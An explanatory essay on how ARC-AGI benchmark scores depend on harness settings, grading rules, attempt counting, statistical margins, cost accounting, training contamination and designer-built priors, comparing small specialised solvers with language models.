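OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones under the official harness. When OpenAI's researchers looked at the recordings, they found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also cut off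 the oldest part.

OpenAI changed two settings. It let the model keep its reasoning, and it replaced cutting the record with compaction, which summarises the model's earlier work when the record gets too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the new settings.

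OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own model, and these results are for the public games only. But ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, found the same effect on the semi-private games in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It tested GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The table shows the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

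| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

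GPT-6 Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every effort level. The Standard results alone suggest that the model depends heavily on long reasoning, while the Provider Adapter results suggest that effort makes almost no difference. The model also scored lower at "low" effort than with none, which is a further reason not to read too much into any single result.

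GPT-6 Astra's scores of 99.9% and 62.7% are both accurate if each is reported with the harness used to get it. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%, according to EconoTimes (2026). A researcher who wanted to show that a small solver beats GPT-6 Astra would have just as much reason to quote the 62.7%. Faisal reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% also came from the Provider Adapter.

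The way a game is described matters here too. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) scores nine ways of presenting ARC-AGI-3 games against an answer key that the researchers wrote beforehand. A text that listed every cell scored 3 out of 28. One that included a guess at each object's role, the evidence for it and a move to test it scored 20, and adding the spatial relations between objects raised this to 25. The scores seem to measure how well each description captured the game, and don't show how well a model then played it. Like ARGA's object list, the better descriptions already contained part of the interpretation.

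### One standard harness, or the best one for each model

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models under the same conditions. If each company brought its own software, part of the difference between two scores would come from the engineers' work on that software. The foundation also argues that a truly general system should solve the games with only a minimal interface, since people solve them without special preparation.

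Special preparation can produce a misleading score. The Decoder reports on tests with Duke University in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The strategies that people had built into the harness did not help outside the game they came from.

Other harnesses are harder to classify. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The harness contains no solutions to particular games, but its designers decided how the model should approach an unknown game. They also reran any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result, so some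 of the gain comes from extra attempts.

A shared harness may favor some models over others, which is the argument for testing each model with its best settings. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and lets them do so in ChatGPT, so a harness that deletes it tests them under a condition that ordinary users never encounter. Another company's model might lose less performance under the same harness, and the ranking would then partly reflect how well each model suited the harness. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended standard settings as a way to keep the comparison fair, but it also reports a dispute over whether the foundation had used an outdated way of connecting to OpenAI's models.

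According to Noqta, Chollet has proposed a compromise that would prohibit harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general settings available to every customer. This would permit retained reasoning and rule out the harness that scored 97.1% on one game and nothing on the next. The rule is sensible because a general setting contains no information about the test. ARC Prize now publishes results from both of its harnesses, labeled separately.

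The foundation's policy is also a useful example of how to report other test conditions. The foundation uses a single run, allows no code or web search unless it states otherwise, and tests models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 by asking directly for the output grid. It sets a limit of $10,000 per run, though every GPT-6 Astra run in the table cost more than that.

Under Chollet's rule, GPT-4's 84.1% on 1D-ARC would not count as the model's own score, because it relied on ARGA, a tool made for ARC. The 73.1% is harder to classify, because writing and running Python is a general ability, but the researchers designed the procedure around it. The 41.6% would be the most direct measure of the model itself.

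A ban on help designed for the test doesn't justify the original comparison, because it would also exclude the solver. The ban makes sense between two general systems, but Joffe and Eliasmith's program consists almost entirely of such help. Applying the ban only to GPT-4 puts it at a disadvantage. If the aim is to find the best 1D-ARC solver, both sides should be allowed any tools they like, and ARGA beats them both. For comparing how well two systems infer a rule from the same objects, the relevant scores are 84.1% and 83.1%, and the solver has no lead over a language model from 2023.

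## How answers are graded and scores counted

GPT-4 scored 84.1% on 1D-ARC when given an object list, and Joffe and Eliasmith's solver scored 83.1%. Each system had one attempt per task, and only a perfect answer counted. Many published comparisons don't match scoring rules this closely. Researchers may allow several attempts, count test inputs instead of whole tasks, or leave training out of the cost, and each choice helps some solvers more than others.

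### Copying errors

A language model that answers directly writes the output grid cell by cell. Even if it finds the right rule, it scores nothing if it gets one cell wrong. If it writes each cell correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all n cells right is p<sup>n</sup>. With 99% accuracy per cell and a 10 by 10 grid, that chance is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. The table shows the chance of a perfect grid for a solver that already knows the rule.

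| Accuracy per cell | 7 cells (a short 1D-ARC row) | 25 cells (Mini-ARC) | 100 cells | 900 cells (the largest ARC grid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93% | 78% | 37% | 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 41% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 91% |

A rule-search program runs its rule as code, so it doesn't make errors in individual cells when applying the rule. On 100-cell grids, a program that found the rule in half of the tasks would score 50%, beating a language model that found every rule but got one cell in a hundred wrong. Exact-match scoring therefore favours rule-search programs over any solver that predicts grids directly, including small neural networks such as HRM.

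The calculation overstates the problem because errors tend to cluster in the same grid. A model that leaves out a row gets many cells wrong in one grid but may get its other grids entirely right. In *Language-Guided Abstraction for Visual Reasoning*, Ye, Wang and Wang (2026) trained L-VARC, a version of VARC, the network that treats grids as images, by adding written descriptions of the tasks to its training. L-VARC got 78% of cells right on validation tasks during training. If its errors were independent, almost none of its 100-cell grids would be perfect, yet it answered about half of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks perfectly. Some of the difference arises because L-VARC trains further on each task before answering.

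Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) show in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that a model's score can fall far below its grasp of the rules. They gave three language models the ConceptARC puzzles as text and as pictures, and asked for both the rule and the output grid. OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning effort, got 77.1% of the grids right from text and 5.6% from pictures. A substantial share of the rules the models stated for the pictures were correct, but the models often misjudged the size of the grid or failed to apply the rule. When o3 could run Python, its score on the pictures rose to 29.2%.

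With text, copying errors can't have lowered o3's score by more than 23 points, since all its failures add up to only that much. They were probably a bigger problem for GPT-4 in 2023, and may be part of why it did better on ARC when it turned its rules into code than when it produced the grids itself.

### Partial credit and rejected formats

Giving credit for each correct cell would reduce the penalty for slips, but it would also reward solvers that had not found the rule. In the task from the first section in which coloured cells fall to the bottom, the correct answer has twelve cells, nine of them empty. A blank grid would score 75%, a copy of the test input would score 67%, and a solver that let the 4 overwrite the 5 would score 83%. Scores this close together are poor evidence of which solver understood the rule. A per-cell score is useful for following a network's progress during training,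 as Ye and colleagues do, but it is not comparable with another system's exact-match score.

Graders also have to decide how to treat a correct grid in the wrong format. Beger and colleagues followed ARC Prize's criteria, which required an answer to match the official grid and be in the requested format. Most of the wrong answers were valid grids with the wrong contents, but a small share had uneven rows or entries that weren't whole numbers, mainly when the puzzles were presented as images. Mondorf and colleagues were more lenient. They took the last valid set of bracketed rows in each response and accepted spaces or commas between cells, as well as grids written as Python lists.

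A grid with uneven rows is wrong under either a strict or a lenient policy. The choice matters when a model writes the right cells with the wrong punctuation or adds a sentence of explanation. A specialised solver never loses points this way, because its developers wrote the code that produces its output. According to the notes on ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, tasks without an output also count as wrong, so a language model that runs out of time or tokens gets the same score as one that answers incorrectly.

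### Tasks with more than one reasonable rule

Exact-match scoring assumes each task has one right answer, but a few examples can fit several rules. In one ConceptARC task, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Beger and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every demonstration pair but gave the wrong grid for the test input.

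A person looking at coloured shapes would be unlikely to rank red above blue, but Gemini received the colours as digits, which have an order. ARC's colours have no order, so it is reasonable to mark the answer wrong. However, the developers of a specialised solver can prevent this mistake, as Joffe and Eliasmith did by giving different colours unrelated vectors. Ambiguous tasks also favour solvers whose developers know which kinds of rules the puzzle-makers prefer.

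Benchmarks differ in how they handle ambiguous puzzles. In *ARCANA* (2026), a set of grid puzzles based on analogies, only the official grid counts as correct. Its developers argue that people who found a puzzle unclear were unsure about the analogy, and that each puzzle still has only one correct output. ARC Prize (2025) says in its announcement of ARC-AGI-2 that some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and need two guesses. The second guess also gives some protection against mistakes in the tasks. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* suggests that multiple valid solutions may be one reason people's average score is so low. Some unintended ambiguity probably remains, as it did in the first versions of Mondorf and colleagues' generated tasks.

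### One attempt, two attempts or any candidate

Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved with one answer, and pass@2 the share solved when either of two answers may be correct. Some papers also report an "oracle" score, which counts a task as solved if the right grid appears anywhere among the solver's candidates. L-VARC, for example, chooses its answers by a vote among hundreds of candidates, as VARC does. Ye and colleagues give all three scores for ARC-AGI-1, along with those from their own run of the original VARC:

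| Solver | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARC | 49.75% | 55.63% | 63.75% |
| L-VARC | 50.62% | 55.37% | 64.50% |

L-VARC produced the right grid for 64.50% of the tasks but ranked it first for only 50.62%. Better ranking could add up to about 14 points. Users can't get that full gain today, because picking the right candidate every time requires knowing the answer. The higher figure is an oracle score, which counts a task as solved if any candidate is right, so a program that listed every possible grid would score 100%.

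Which network scores higher also depends on how many attempts are counted. L-VARC is ahead with one attempt and slightly behind with two, the number ARC's rules allow. Ye and colleagues highlight the one-attempt result.

Extra attempts help any solver that produces varied answers. If each attempt at a task has an independent chance q of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>. With q at 10%, this gives 19% for two attempts and 65% for ten. In practice, attempts are rarely independent, and L-VARC gained less than five points from its second attempt.

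Oracle scores can appear under other names. mvakde's small transformer solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks, or 55% when counting every task solved in at least one of several runs. The developer fairly presents the 55% only as a sign that higher scores are possible. The 100% often given for humans on ARC-AGI-2 is a similar combined score.

### Test inputs or whole tasks

A ConceptARC task has three test inputs, so a solver can get part of a task right. Joffe and Eliasmith's solver answered 108 of the 528 test inputs correctly, which is 20.5%. The same answers score 11.4% when counted by whole task, because the solver got all three inputs right in 20 of the 176 tasks.

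The lower figure is encouraging for the solver. If its correct answers had fallen at random across the test inputs, it would have completed only one or two tasks. Completing 20 suggests that it often found a rule that worked on all of a task's test inputs. Concepts with the same score on test inputs can also differ in completed tasks. The solver got 6 of 30 test inputs right for both "extract objects" and "filled and not filled", but it completed two tasks in the first concept and none in the second.

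A solver that makes occasional slips scores lower when whole tasks are counted than when test inputs are counted. A language model that has the right rule and writes 90% of its grids without error would complete 73% of tasks with three test inputs, and 35% of the ten-input tasks in Mondorf and colleagues' set. A program that runs the right rule loses no points under either method. However, counting test inputs gives more credit for lucky answers.

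The main risk is comparing a score that counts tasks with one that counts test inputs. GPT-4's published ConceptARC score of 19.2% counts test inputs, and the solver's matching score is 17.3%. Using the solver's task score of 11.4% instead would exaggerate GPT-4's lead. Joffe and Eliasmith avoid this mistake and explain the difference above their table. Papers also use the word "task" differently. Beger and colleagues call each test input a task, so they count 480 tasks in ConceptARC.

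A third method gives each task equal weight but allows partial credit. L-VARC's 50.62% of 400 tasks comes to 202.5, so Ye and colleagues seem to have given half a point when a solver got one of two test inputs right. Half a point matters more when scores are low. On the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, L-VARC beat VARC by 6.67% to 6.25%, a difference of half a task. Ye and colleagues take this small gap as a sign that L-VARC's abstract rules transfer better to new tasks.

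### How much of HRM's drop could be chance

HRM scored 41% on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 32% on 100 semi-private ones. To judge a drop like this, one needs the margin of error of each score. If a solver gets a share p of n independent tasks right, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. For the difference between two separate sets of tasks, the standard errors combine as √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

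| | Result | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 public tasks | 41% | 2.5 points | ±4.8 points |
| 100 semi-private tasks | 32% | 4.7 points | ±9.1 points |
| Drop | 9 points | 5.3 points | ±10.3 points |

The margin of error is larger than the drop, so chance could explain all of it. If the two sets were equally hard for HRM, a gap of at least nine points in either direction would still occur about one time in ten. That is unusual enough to leave room for other explanations. A well-supported one is that the public tasks are easier, as ARC Prize states in its testing policy. Under the same policy, ARC Prize considers scores within 10 points of each other to be in good agreement.

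HRM may still be somewhat overfitted to the public tasks, but we can't tell from these scores. They do rule out a collapse on the semi-private tasks, where even the low end of the margin of error, about 23%, is far above the 10% or less that ARC Prize thought an overfitted system might score.

The public and semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-2 are about equally hard. HRM scored 5% on the public set and 2% on the semi-private set. Out of 120 tasks, that is six solved versus two or three, which is too few to conclude much from.

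### Comparing two solvers on the same tasks

When two solvers attempt the same tasks, researchers can compare them task by task, which usually gives a smaller margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error of these paired differences. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives its formula as √(Var(d) / n), where d is the difference between the two scores on each task and n is the number of tasks. If both solvers succeed or both fail, d is zero, so only the tasks on which they differ add much to the error.

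With one attempt, L-VARC scored 0.87 points higher than VARC, a lead of three to four tasks. Ye and colleagues ran each network three times, and L-VARC's worst run beat VARC's best, so the lead probably isn't due to lucky random starting weights. But every run used the same 400 tasks, so we can't tell from them whether L-VARC would also win on a different 400.

Their results by category suggest that it might not. L-VARC gained eight tasks in one category, six in another and one in a third, and lost one in a fourth, for a net gain of 14. Its overall lead is smaller than that, so it must have lost about ten tasks outside these four categories. If these counts come from the same runs as the main result, the two networks differed on at least 26 tasks. This gives a margin of error of at least 2.5 points either way, about three times the lead.

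### Nine hundred tasks or 18 types

For Joffe and Eliasmith's score of 83.1% on the 900 tasks in 1D-ARC, the simple margin-of-error formula gives plus or minus 2.4 points. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but they aren't, because each rule is used in 50 tasks, and the solver's result on the 50th "Move 1" task adds very little information to its results on the first 49.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for groups of related questions like these. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, estimates them by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random instead of single questions. The groups in 1D-ARC are all the same size, so a simpler method is to treat the 18 type scores as the sample. They range from 12% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 30 points, so the standard error is 30/√18, or about 7 points. With so few types, the multiplier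 for a 95% margin is 2.11 instead of 1.96, so the margin is about 15 points.

The margin is 2.4 points for the solver's performance on fresh tasks from the same 18 generators. For its performance on other simple one-row rules, the margin should be closer to 15 points, and even this is optimistic, because Xu and colleagues chose the 18 rules deliberately instead of drawing them at random.

GPT-4 with a plain prompt did much worse than the solver on 1D-ARC, even under the stricter calculation. The solver's lead averages 41.6 points across the types, with a margin of 17, so it is somewhere between about 25 and 59 points. Merging the nearly identical Move 1, Move 2 and Move 3 into one type lowers the average only slightly, to 39 points with a margin of 18.

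The closer comparisons are less certain. GPT-4 with an object list scored one point higher than the solver, but the margin of error was 15 points, so the test can't rank them. The solver led GPT-4 writing Python programs by ten points, but GPT-4 was tested on only six tasks of each type, and that lead would probably also fall within the margin of error. On ConceptARC, GPT-4's 1.9-point lead has a margin of error of 8.5 points when the 16 concepts are treated as the sample, which supports Joffe and Eliasmith's description of the two systems as comparable.

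Counting wins by type can also mislead. The solver beat GPT-4 on 17 of the 18 types, but only by 14 tasks to 10 on Mirror and 48 to 44 on Scaling. With 50 tasks per type, chance could easily produce either of these results, or the one on Recolour by Size Comparison. Eighteen comparisons should also produce about one false positive at the usual 5% threshold. *evalci* adjusts for this across every comparison, including any that a researcher doesn't report. After this adjustment, the lead on Padded Fill would no longer be convincing either, which leaves 13 clear wins.

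### What a cost per task includes

A small solver may be worth using even if it only ties with a language model, provided that it is cheaper. The cost per task has two parts:

cost per task = F / n + v

F is the fixed cost of building the solver, n is the number of tasks that share it, and v is the cost of running the solver on one more task. Papers differ in what they include in F and in the n they divide it by.

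ARC Prize paid $148.50 to run HRM on the 100 semi-private tasks, or $1.48 per task. This includes training, because HRM trains and answers in a single run. Training mvakde's transformer and using it to answer all 400 public tasks cost 67 cents in total, based on the rental price of a gaming graphics card. The table compares these two systems with two language models from ARC Prize's March 2025 list, which gives each system a single cost for both versions of ARC.

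| System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Tasks | Cost per task | Includes training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 32% | semi-private | $1.48 | yes |
| mvakde's transformer | 44% | public | $0.0017 | yes |
| o3-mini, high effort | 35% | semi-private | $0.41 | no |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | semi-private | $0.08 | no |

Although HRM has only 27 million weights, it cost more than three times as much per task as o3-mini, a language model with a similar score. But HRM's figure includes its training, while o3-mini's is only the price that OpenAI charges for answers. ARC Prize's policy doesn't limit how much developers may spend on training beforehand, which favours systems that did most of their learning before the test.

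mvakde's figure of 0.17 cents per task has the opposite problem. It is low partly because n is large, with 400 tasks sharing the training. Someone with a single new puzzle might pay most of the 67 cents, or else train on that puzzle alone and accept a much lower chance of solving it. mvakde has accepted that dividing by the number of tasks makes little sense for such systems, and now reports the total.

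When systems are compared on score and cost, the scores also have to come from the same test. In an earlier post, *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, mvakde placed a public score of 27.5% on a chart of private scores, admitted that this was "shady", and predicted that the private score would be even higher. HRM's private score, however, was lower than its public score.

Chollet and colleagues report that the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of 20 cents per task. Entrants had about $50 of computing for 120 tasks, so the official cost could hardly exceed 42 cents per task. According to Ye and colleagues, the winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach that score, and the 20 cents presumably doesn't cover producing them or training on them.

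Ye and colleagues report that their network, L-VARC, has only 18 million weights when it answers and takes about four minutes per task. Before that, it trains for 32 hours on two graphics cards. The training uses task descriptions that were written by people and shortened by DeepSeek-V3, so it still depends partly on a large language model. Ye and colleagues have published the shortened descriptions so that nobody has to pay for them again.

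People are also expensive when costs are counted this way. ARC Prize gives $17 per task for its human testers, mostly because of the attendance fee, and thinks $2 to $5 would be closer to the real cost. The cost of a specialised solver could just as reasonably include its developers' working time, especially if they wrote its operations by hand. A week of a researcher's salary would far exceed the computing bill for most of these systems. The cost per task would then depend almost entirely on how many tasks the finished solver could handle, and a solver for 18 rules could handle few.

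A fair report would give the cost of one more task, the cost of training, and a rough estimate of the human work, with the hardware and prices used. Joffe and Eliasmith give no figure for their "tiny fraction" claim, even when they repeat it for KidsARC and ConceptARC. A time per task on a named processor would have been enough to check the running cost.

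## What each side knew before the test

A specialised solver's hand-written operations and a language model's training are both preparation, and either can raise a score without any better reasoning during the test. Chollet's definition of intelligence allows for this by judging skill against the knowledge and practice behind it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, summarised what each task contributes to a system's intelligence as

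skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows about the task at the start, and experience is what it learns about the task in training. Generalisation difficulty is higher the more the test differs from the practice. The formal definition of priors is

P = (H(S) − H(S | system)) / H(S)

where H(S) is the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and H(S | system) is the length of what remains to be written if one already has the system. Take the task in which coloured cells fall to the bottom. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that its shortest solution takes 200 bits from scratch, but only 20 bits in a language that already contains GRAVITY. P is then 180/200, or 0.9, so the designer has supplied nine tenths of the solution.

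Chollet notes that his measure of intelligence barely penalises a large system for knowledge irrelevant to the task. Knowing French history does not help GPT-4 on ARC, but knowing code for handling grids may.

Nobody can calculate these quantities for real systems, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Chollet therefore recommends comparing the intelligence of two systems only if they start with similar priors. Joffe and Eliasmith's solver and GPT-4 don't start with similar priors, so their scores show which did better on 1D-ARC, but not which is more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

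Chollet also counts what the developer knew. He asks whether a system can handle situations that neither it nor its developer has seen, whereas machine learning researchers usually ask whether it can handle examples that are new to the system. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Chollet objects that the developer of such a program can read the test, work out the general solution and write it into the code, so the developer has solved the problems rather than the program.

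### ARC tasks in the training of language models

The published ARC-AGI-1 tasks have been online since 2019. Moffitt points out that the 400 training tasks would fit on a floppy disk. Solutions are online too. In 2025 Google held a contest for the shortest Python program that solves each training task, partly to build a public collection that could help train solvers. *PotARCin* checked three of the top entries and an older set of programs, and found a correct solution for 394 of the 400 tasks.

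A language model can be trained on this material by accident, because its developers collect text from all over the web. Some developers have also used it deliberately. According to *PotARCin*, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. This is allowed, because those tasks are meant for practice, but it makes a newer model's score on them hard to interpret. Papers on specialised solvers often report results on this same set.

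The best-known evidence of contamination comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues say their prompt gave the grids as digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those are the correct colours in ARC's scheme. The numbering is arbitrary, so randomly matching the ten colours to numbers would get both right only about one time in 90. Gemini was almost certainly trained on ARC data and identified the format from the digits alone. This doesn't show that the particular task was in its training data, and the colour scheme alone isn't enough to solve a puzzle.

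Chollet and colleagues think the problem goes beyond memorised tasks. In ordinary overfitting, a model learns its training examples too exactly and fails on new ones, which a hidden test set exposes. But a model that has studied enough ARC material may do well even on hidden tasks if they closely resemble the public ones. Suppose a public task makes cells fall to the bottom, and a hidden one makes them slide left until something blocks them. A model that has practised the first has not memorised the second, but it has little left to discover. Chollet and colleagues call this knowledge overfitting and say it is happening on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In its account of the 2025 results, ARC Prize (2025) says it can't tell whether the overfitting is accidental or intentional, or exactly how much it helps.

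Hidden test sets can still reveal cruder cases of overfitting. Under the foundation's 2024 rule, a result counted as overfitted if its public and semi-private scores differed by more than 10 points. The system by Akyürek and colleagues had a gap of 15 points. But the rule can't detect overfitting in a model that scores 10% or less on the public tasks. Chollet and colleagues give GPT-4o's scores as 9% on the public tasks and 5% on the semi-private ones. Even if GPT-4o had memorised every public task it solved and failed every semi-private one, the gap would have been only 9 points.

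Contamination raises a language model's score, so it can't explain why a small solver beat one. It is also unlikely to have affected GPT-4's results on 1D-ARC much, because Xu and colleagues created the set after GPT-4 came out. Contamination is more likely if a researcher repeats the test with a current model, because all 900 tasks have been public for about three years.

### Knowledge that designers build in

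Ferré writes that the name "training tasks" is misleading because the tasks are meant to train AI developers, not AI systems. Developers are supposed to study these tasks, build their solver, and use the evaluation tasks only to test it. Building knowledge into a solver is therefore a normal part of ARC. Chollet himself suggested in 2019 that a solver might start with a language, built from the core knowledge priors, that could express the solution to any ARC task.

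A domain-specific language (DSL) can cover every known task and still be of limited use on new ones. Michael Hodel, who made the RE-ARC generators, wrote solutions to all 400 training tasks in a DSL. Joffe and Eliasmith point out that such comprehensive languages are massive and may still lack what a new task needs. A solver also has to find the right program in the language. Hodel's search program won the 2022 competition, but Ferré lists its score on the private set as 6%.

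Designers can prepare even more precisely for 1D-ARC, because it has no hidden part and its 18 task types are public. Chollet warned in 2019 that if one simple program generates all of a test's tasks, a developer only has to work out what that program does.

There is no sign that Joffe and Eliasmith tailored their operations to the list of types. If they had, they would surely have included reflection, which two of the types need. They also used the same solver on every test set and reported results for complete sets, including a score of 0% on the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks. But they designed the operations around patterns common in ARC, and Xu and colleagues had derived the 1D-ARC rules from ARC tasks. Knowledge of ARC therefore carried over to 1D-ARC, even if nobody intended it to.

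Developers can also tune a solver to a test without reading the tasks, by keeping the version that scores best. Suppose a team tries 20 versions on 400 evaluation tasks, and each version would solve 10% of such tasks in the long run. If their results vary independently, the best version will score about 12.8% on average, by luck. Real versions of a program tend to solve many of the same tasks, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still matters when a paper reports a lead of one or two points.

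A fall in score between public and hidden tasks might seem to reveal such tuning. Ferré's results are a useful check, because he says he looked only at the training tasks when designing MADIL and never at the evaluation tasks:

| Program | Training tasks | Public evaluation tasks | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADIL | 32.1% | 15.1% | 7.0% |
| Icecuber | 44.7% | 30.8% | 20.6% |

MADIL's score roughly halved between the training tasks and the public evaluation tasks, and roughly halved again on the private tasks. The first drop may come partly from operations that suited the training tasks, though people also find the evaluation tasks harder. Reading the evaluation tasks can't have caused the second drop. The private tasks are probably harder for this kind of program, and the competition also allowed fewer attempts. Icecuber's score fell by a smaller proportion, from 30.8% to 20.6%,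 so its drop is not good evidence that its developer had tuned it to the public evaluation tasks.

Choosing a favourable subset of tasks can have a much larger effect. ARGA solved 36% of the 160 tasks its developers selected, which were of the kinds it could express, but only about 12% of all 400 training tasks. Its developers were open about the selection. The effect is even clearer in the fifty easy ARC tasks that Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4. ARGA would score 100% on them by definition, while GPT-4's best score was 46%. These tasks can help researchers study GPT-4's mistakes, but they can't show which system is better.

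### Synthetic tasks made in large numbers

Chollet wanted to prevent developers from achieving a high score through unlimited training data. He wrote in 2019 that ARC's tasks did not lend themselves well to artificial generation, which turned out to be wrong. Researchers now produce new examples of old rules with generators such as RE-ARC and ARC-GEN, and they can also invent new rules. The BARC project started with hand-written programs based on 27% of the public training tasks, then altered and combined them. Its published collection contains about 400,000 tasks.

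New rules are the greater concern, because some may match rules in the hidden set. The leading competition entries have relied heavily on extra material:

- MindsAI had the top score in 2024, 55.5% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. It trained a language model on synthetic tasks and the public evaluation set, then trained it further on each private task.
- The ARChitects scored 53.5% that year with a language model of 8 billion weights and many altered copies of tasks.
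- NVARC won in 2025 with 24% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. It combined an improved version of the ARChitects' method with parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, and made heavy use of synthetic data.

MindsAI's use of the public evaluation set was legitimate, since the competition scored entries on other tasks. But because MindsAI used that set, we would learn very little about its system from a score on it.

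Ferré worries that some private tasks have close matches among the synthetic ones, so that a model could retrieve a solution instead of reasoning its way to one. The total score can't settle this. If a share c of the hidden tasks have a close match, and a solver succeeds on a share a of those and b of the rest, its score is

score = c × a + (1 − c) × b

If the rules for half the hidden tasks appeared in a solver's training data, a solver that got all of those tasks right and 10% of the others would score 55%. A solver whose training data contained none of the rules could also score 55%. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to search the training data for each hidden task's rule, which only someone with access to both the data and the tasks could do.

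There is some evidence against pure retrieval. Chollet and colleagues reported in early 2025 that no system predicting grids directly had scored above 11% without also training on the demonstration pairs of the test tasks. If stored solutions were enough, this extra training should not have made such a large difference. However, the training may help a model find the right stored solution.

These entries also complicate the comparison between small solvers and language models, because MindsAI and the ARChitects started with language models trained on text and then prepared them specifically for ARC. When such a system beats a general chatbot, the result mainly shows how much specific preparation can add to general training.

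### Which side had more help

Critics say that hand-made languages contain the answer in advance, and on 1D-ARC this is nearly true. Joffe and Eliasmith's solver has eleven operations, so choosing one takes fewer than four yes-or-no questions. The solver must still find the objects and settings, but for most of the 18 task types the central idea is already one of those operations.

The usual reply is that a language model has had far more help. Joffe and Eliasmith's solver is not trained before the test, while GPT-4 learned from a vast amount of text and code. Joffe and Eliasmith also argue that a fixed list of ideas is acceptable if it is large enough, because every ARC task must derive from the core knowledge priors. They admit that their own list is too short.

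*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) supports part of this reply. Chollet kept language out of ARC largely so that solvers could not rely on memorised patterns. But many of the best systems turn the puzzles into Python or a DSL, and a model trained on huge amounts of Python has learned many standard ways of handling grids. The paper argues that "language priors re-enter through the back door" in such cases. GPT-4 may have benefited from such priors when it solved 73.1% of a sample of 1D-ARC by writing programs, since its training data probably included thousands of programs that shift items in a list.

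Both sides are right that the other had help, but the total amount of training is a poor way to compare them. Chollet's measure is based on how much of the solution a system already has. By that measure, the critics of the hand-made language have the stronger case on 1D-ARC in 2023, because MOVE, FILL and HOLLOW correspond almost directly to task types, while GPT-4 had general coding knowledge and no chance to practise on the set. Recent models, however, have probably seen the public ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tasks, solutions to them and many imitations, so a small solver may well be less prepared than they are.

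### Tests with new tasks

The most direct way to remove specific preparation is to finish both systems first and then have someone else write new task types. For 1D-ARC, one could be:

```
Pair A      0330200  ->  0220300
Pair B      4400010  ->  1100040
Pair C      0777080  ->  0888070

Test input  0050660  ->  ?
```

The two blocks swap colours, so the answer is 0060550. The rule is simple and needs only core knowledge, but it is not among the 18 published types. Joffe and Eliasmith's solver would probably fail, because it processes each object separately and the new colour of one block depends on the other. The test would ensure that nobody had prepared for this set of rules, but it would not make the two sides' knowledge equal, because a language model's training data may include colour swaps.

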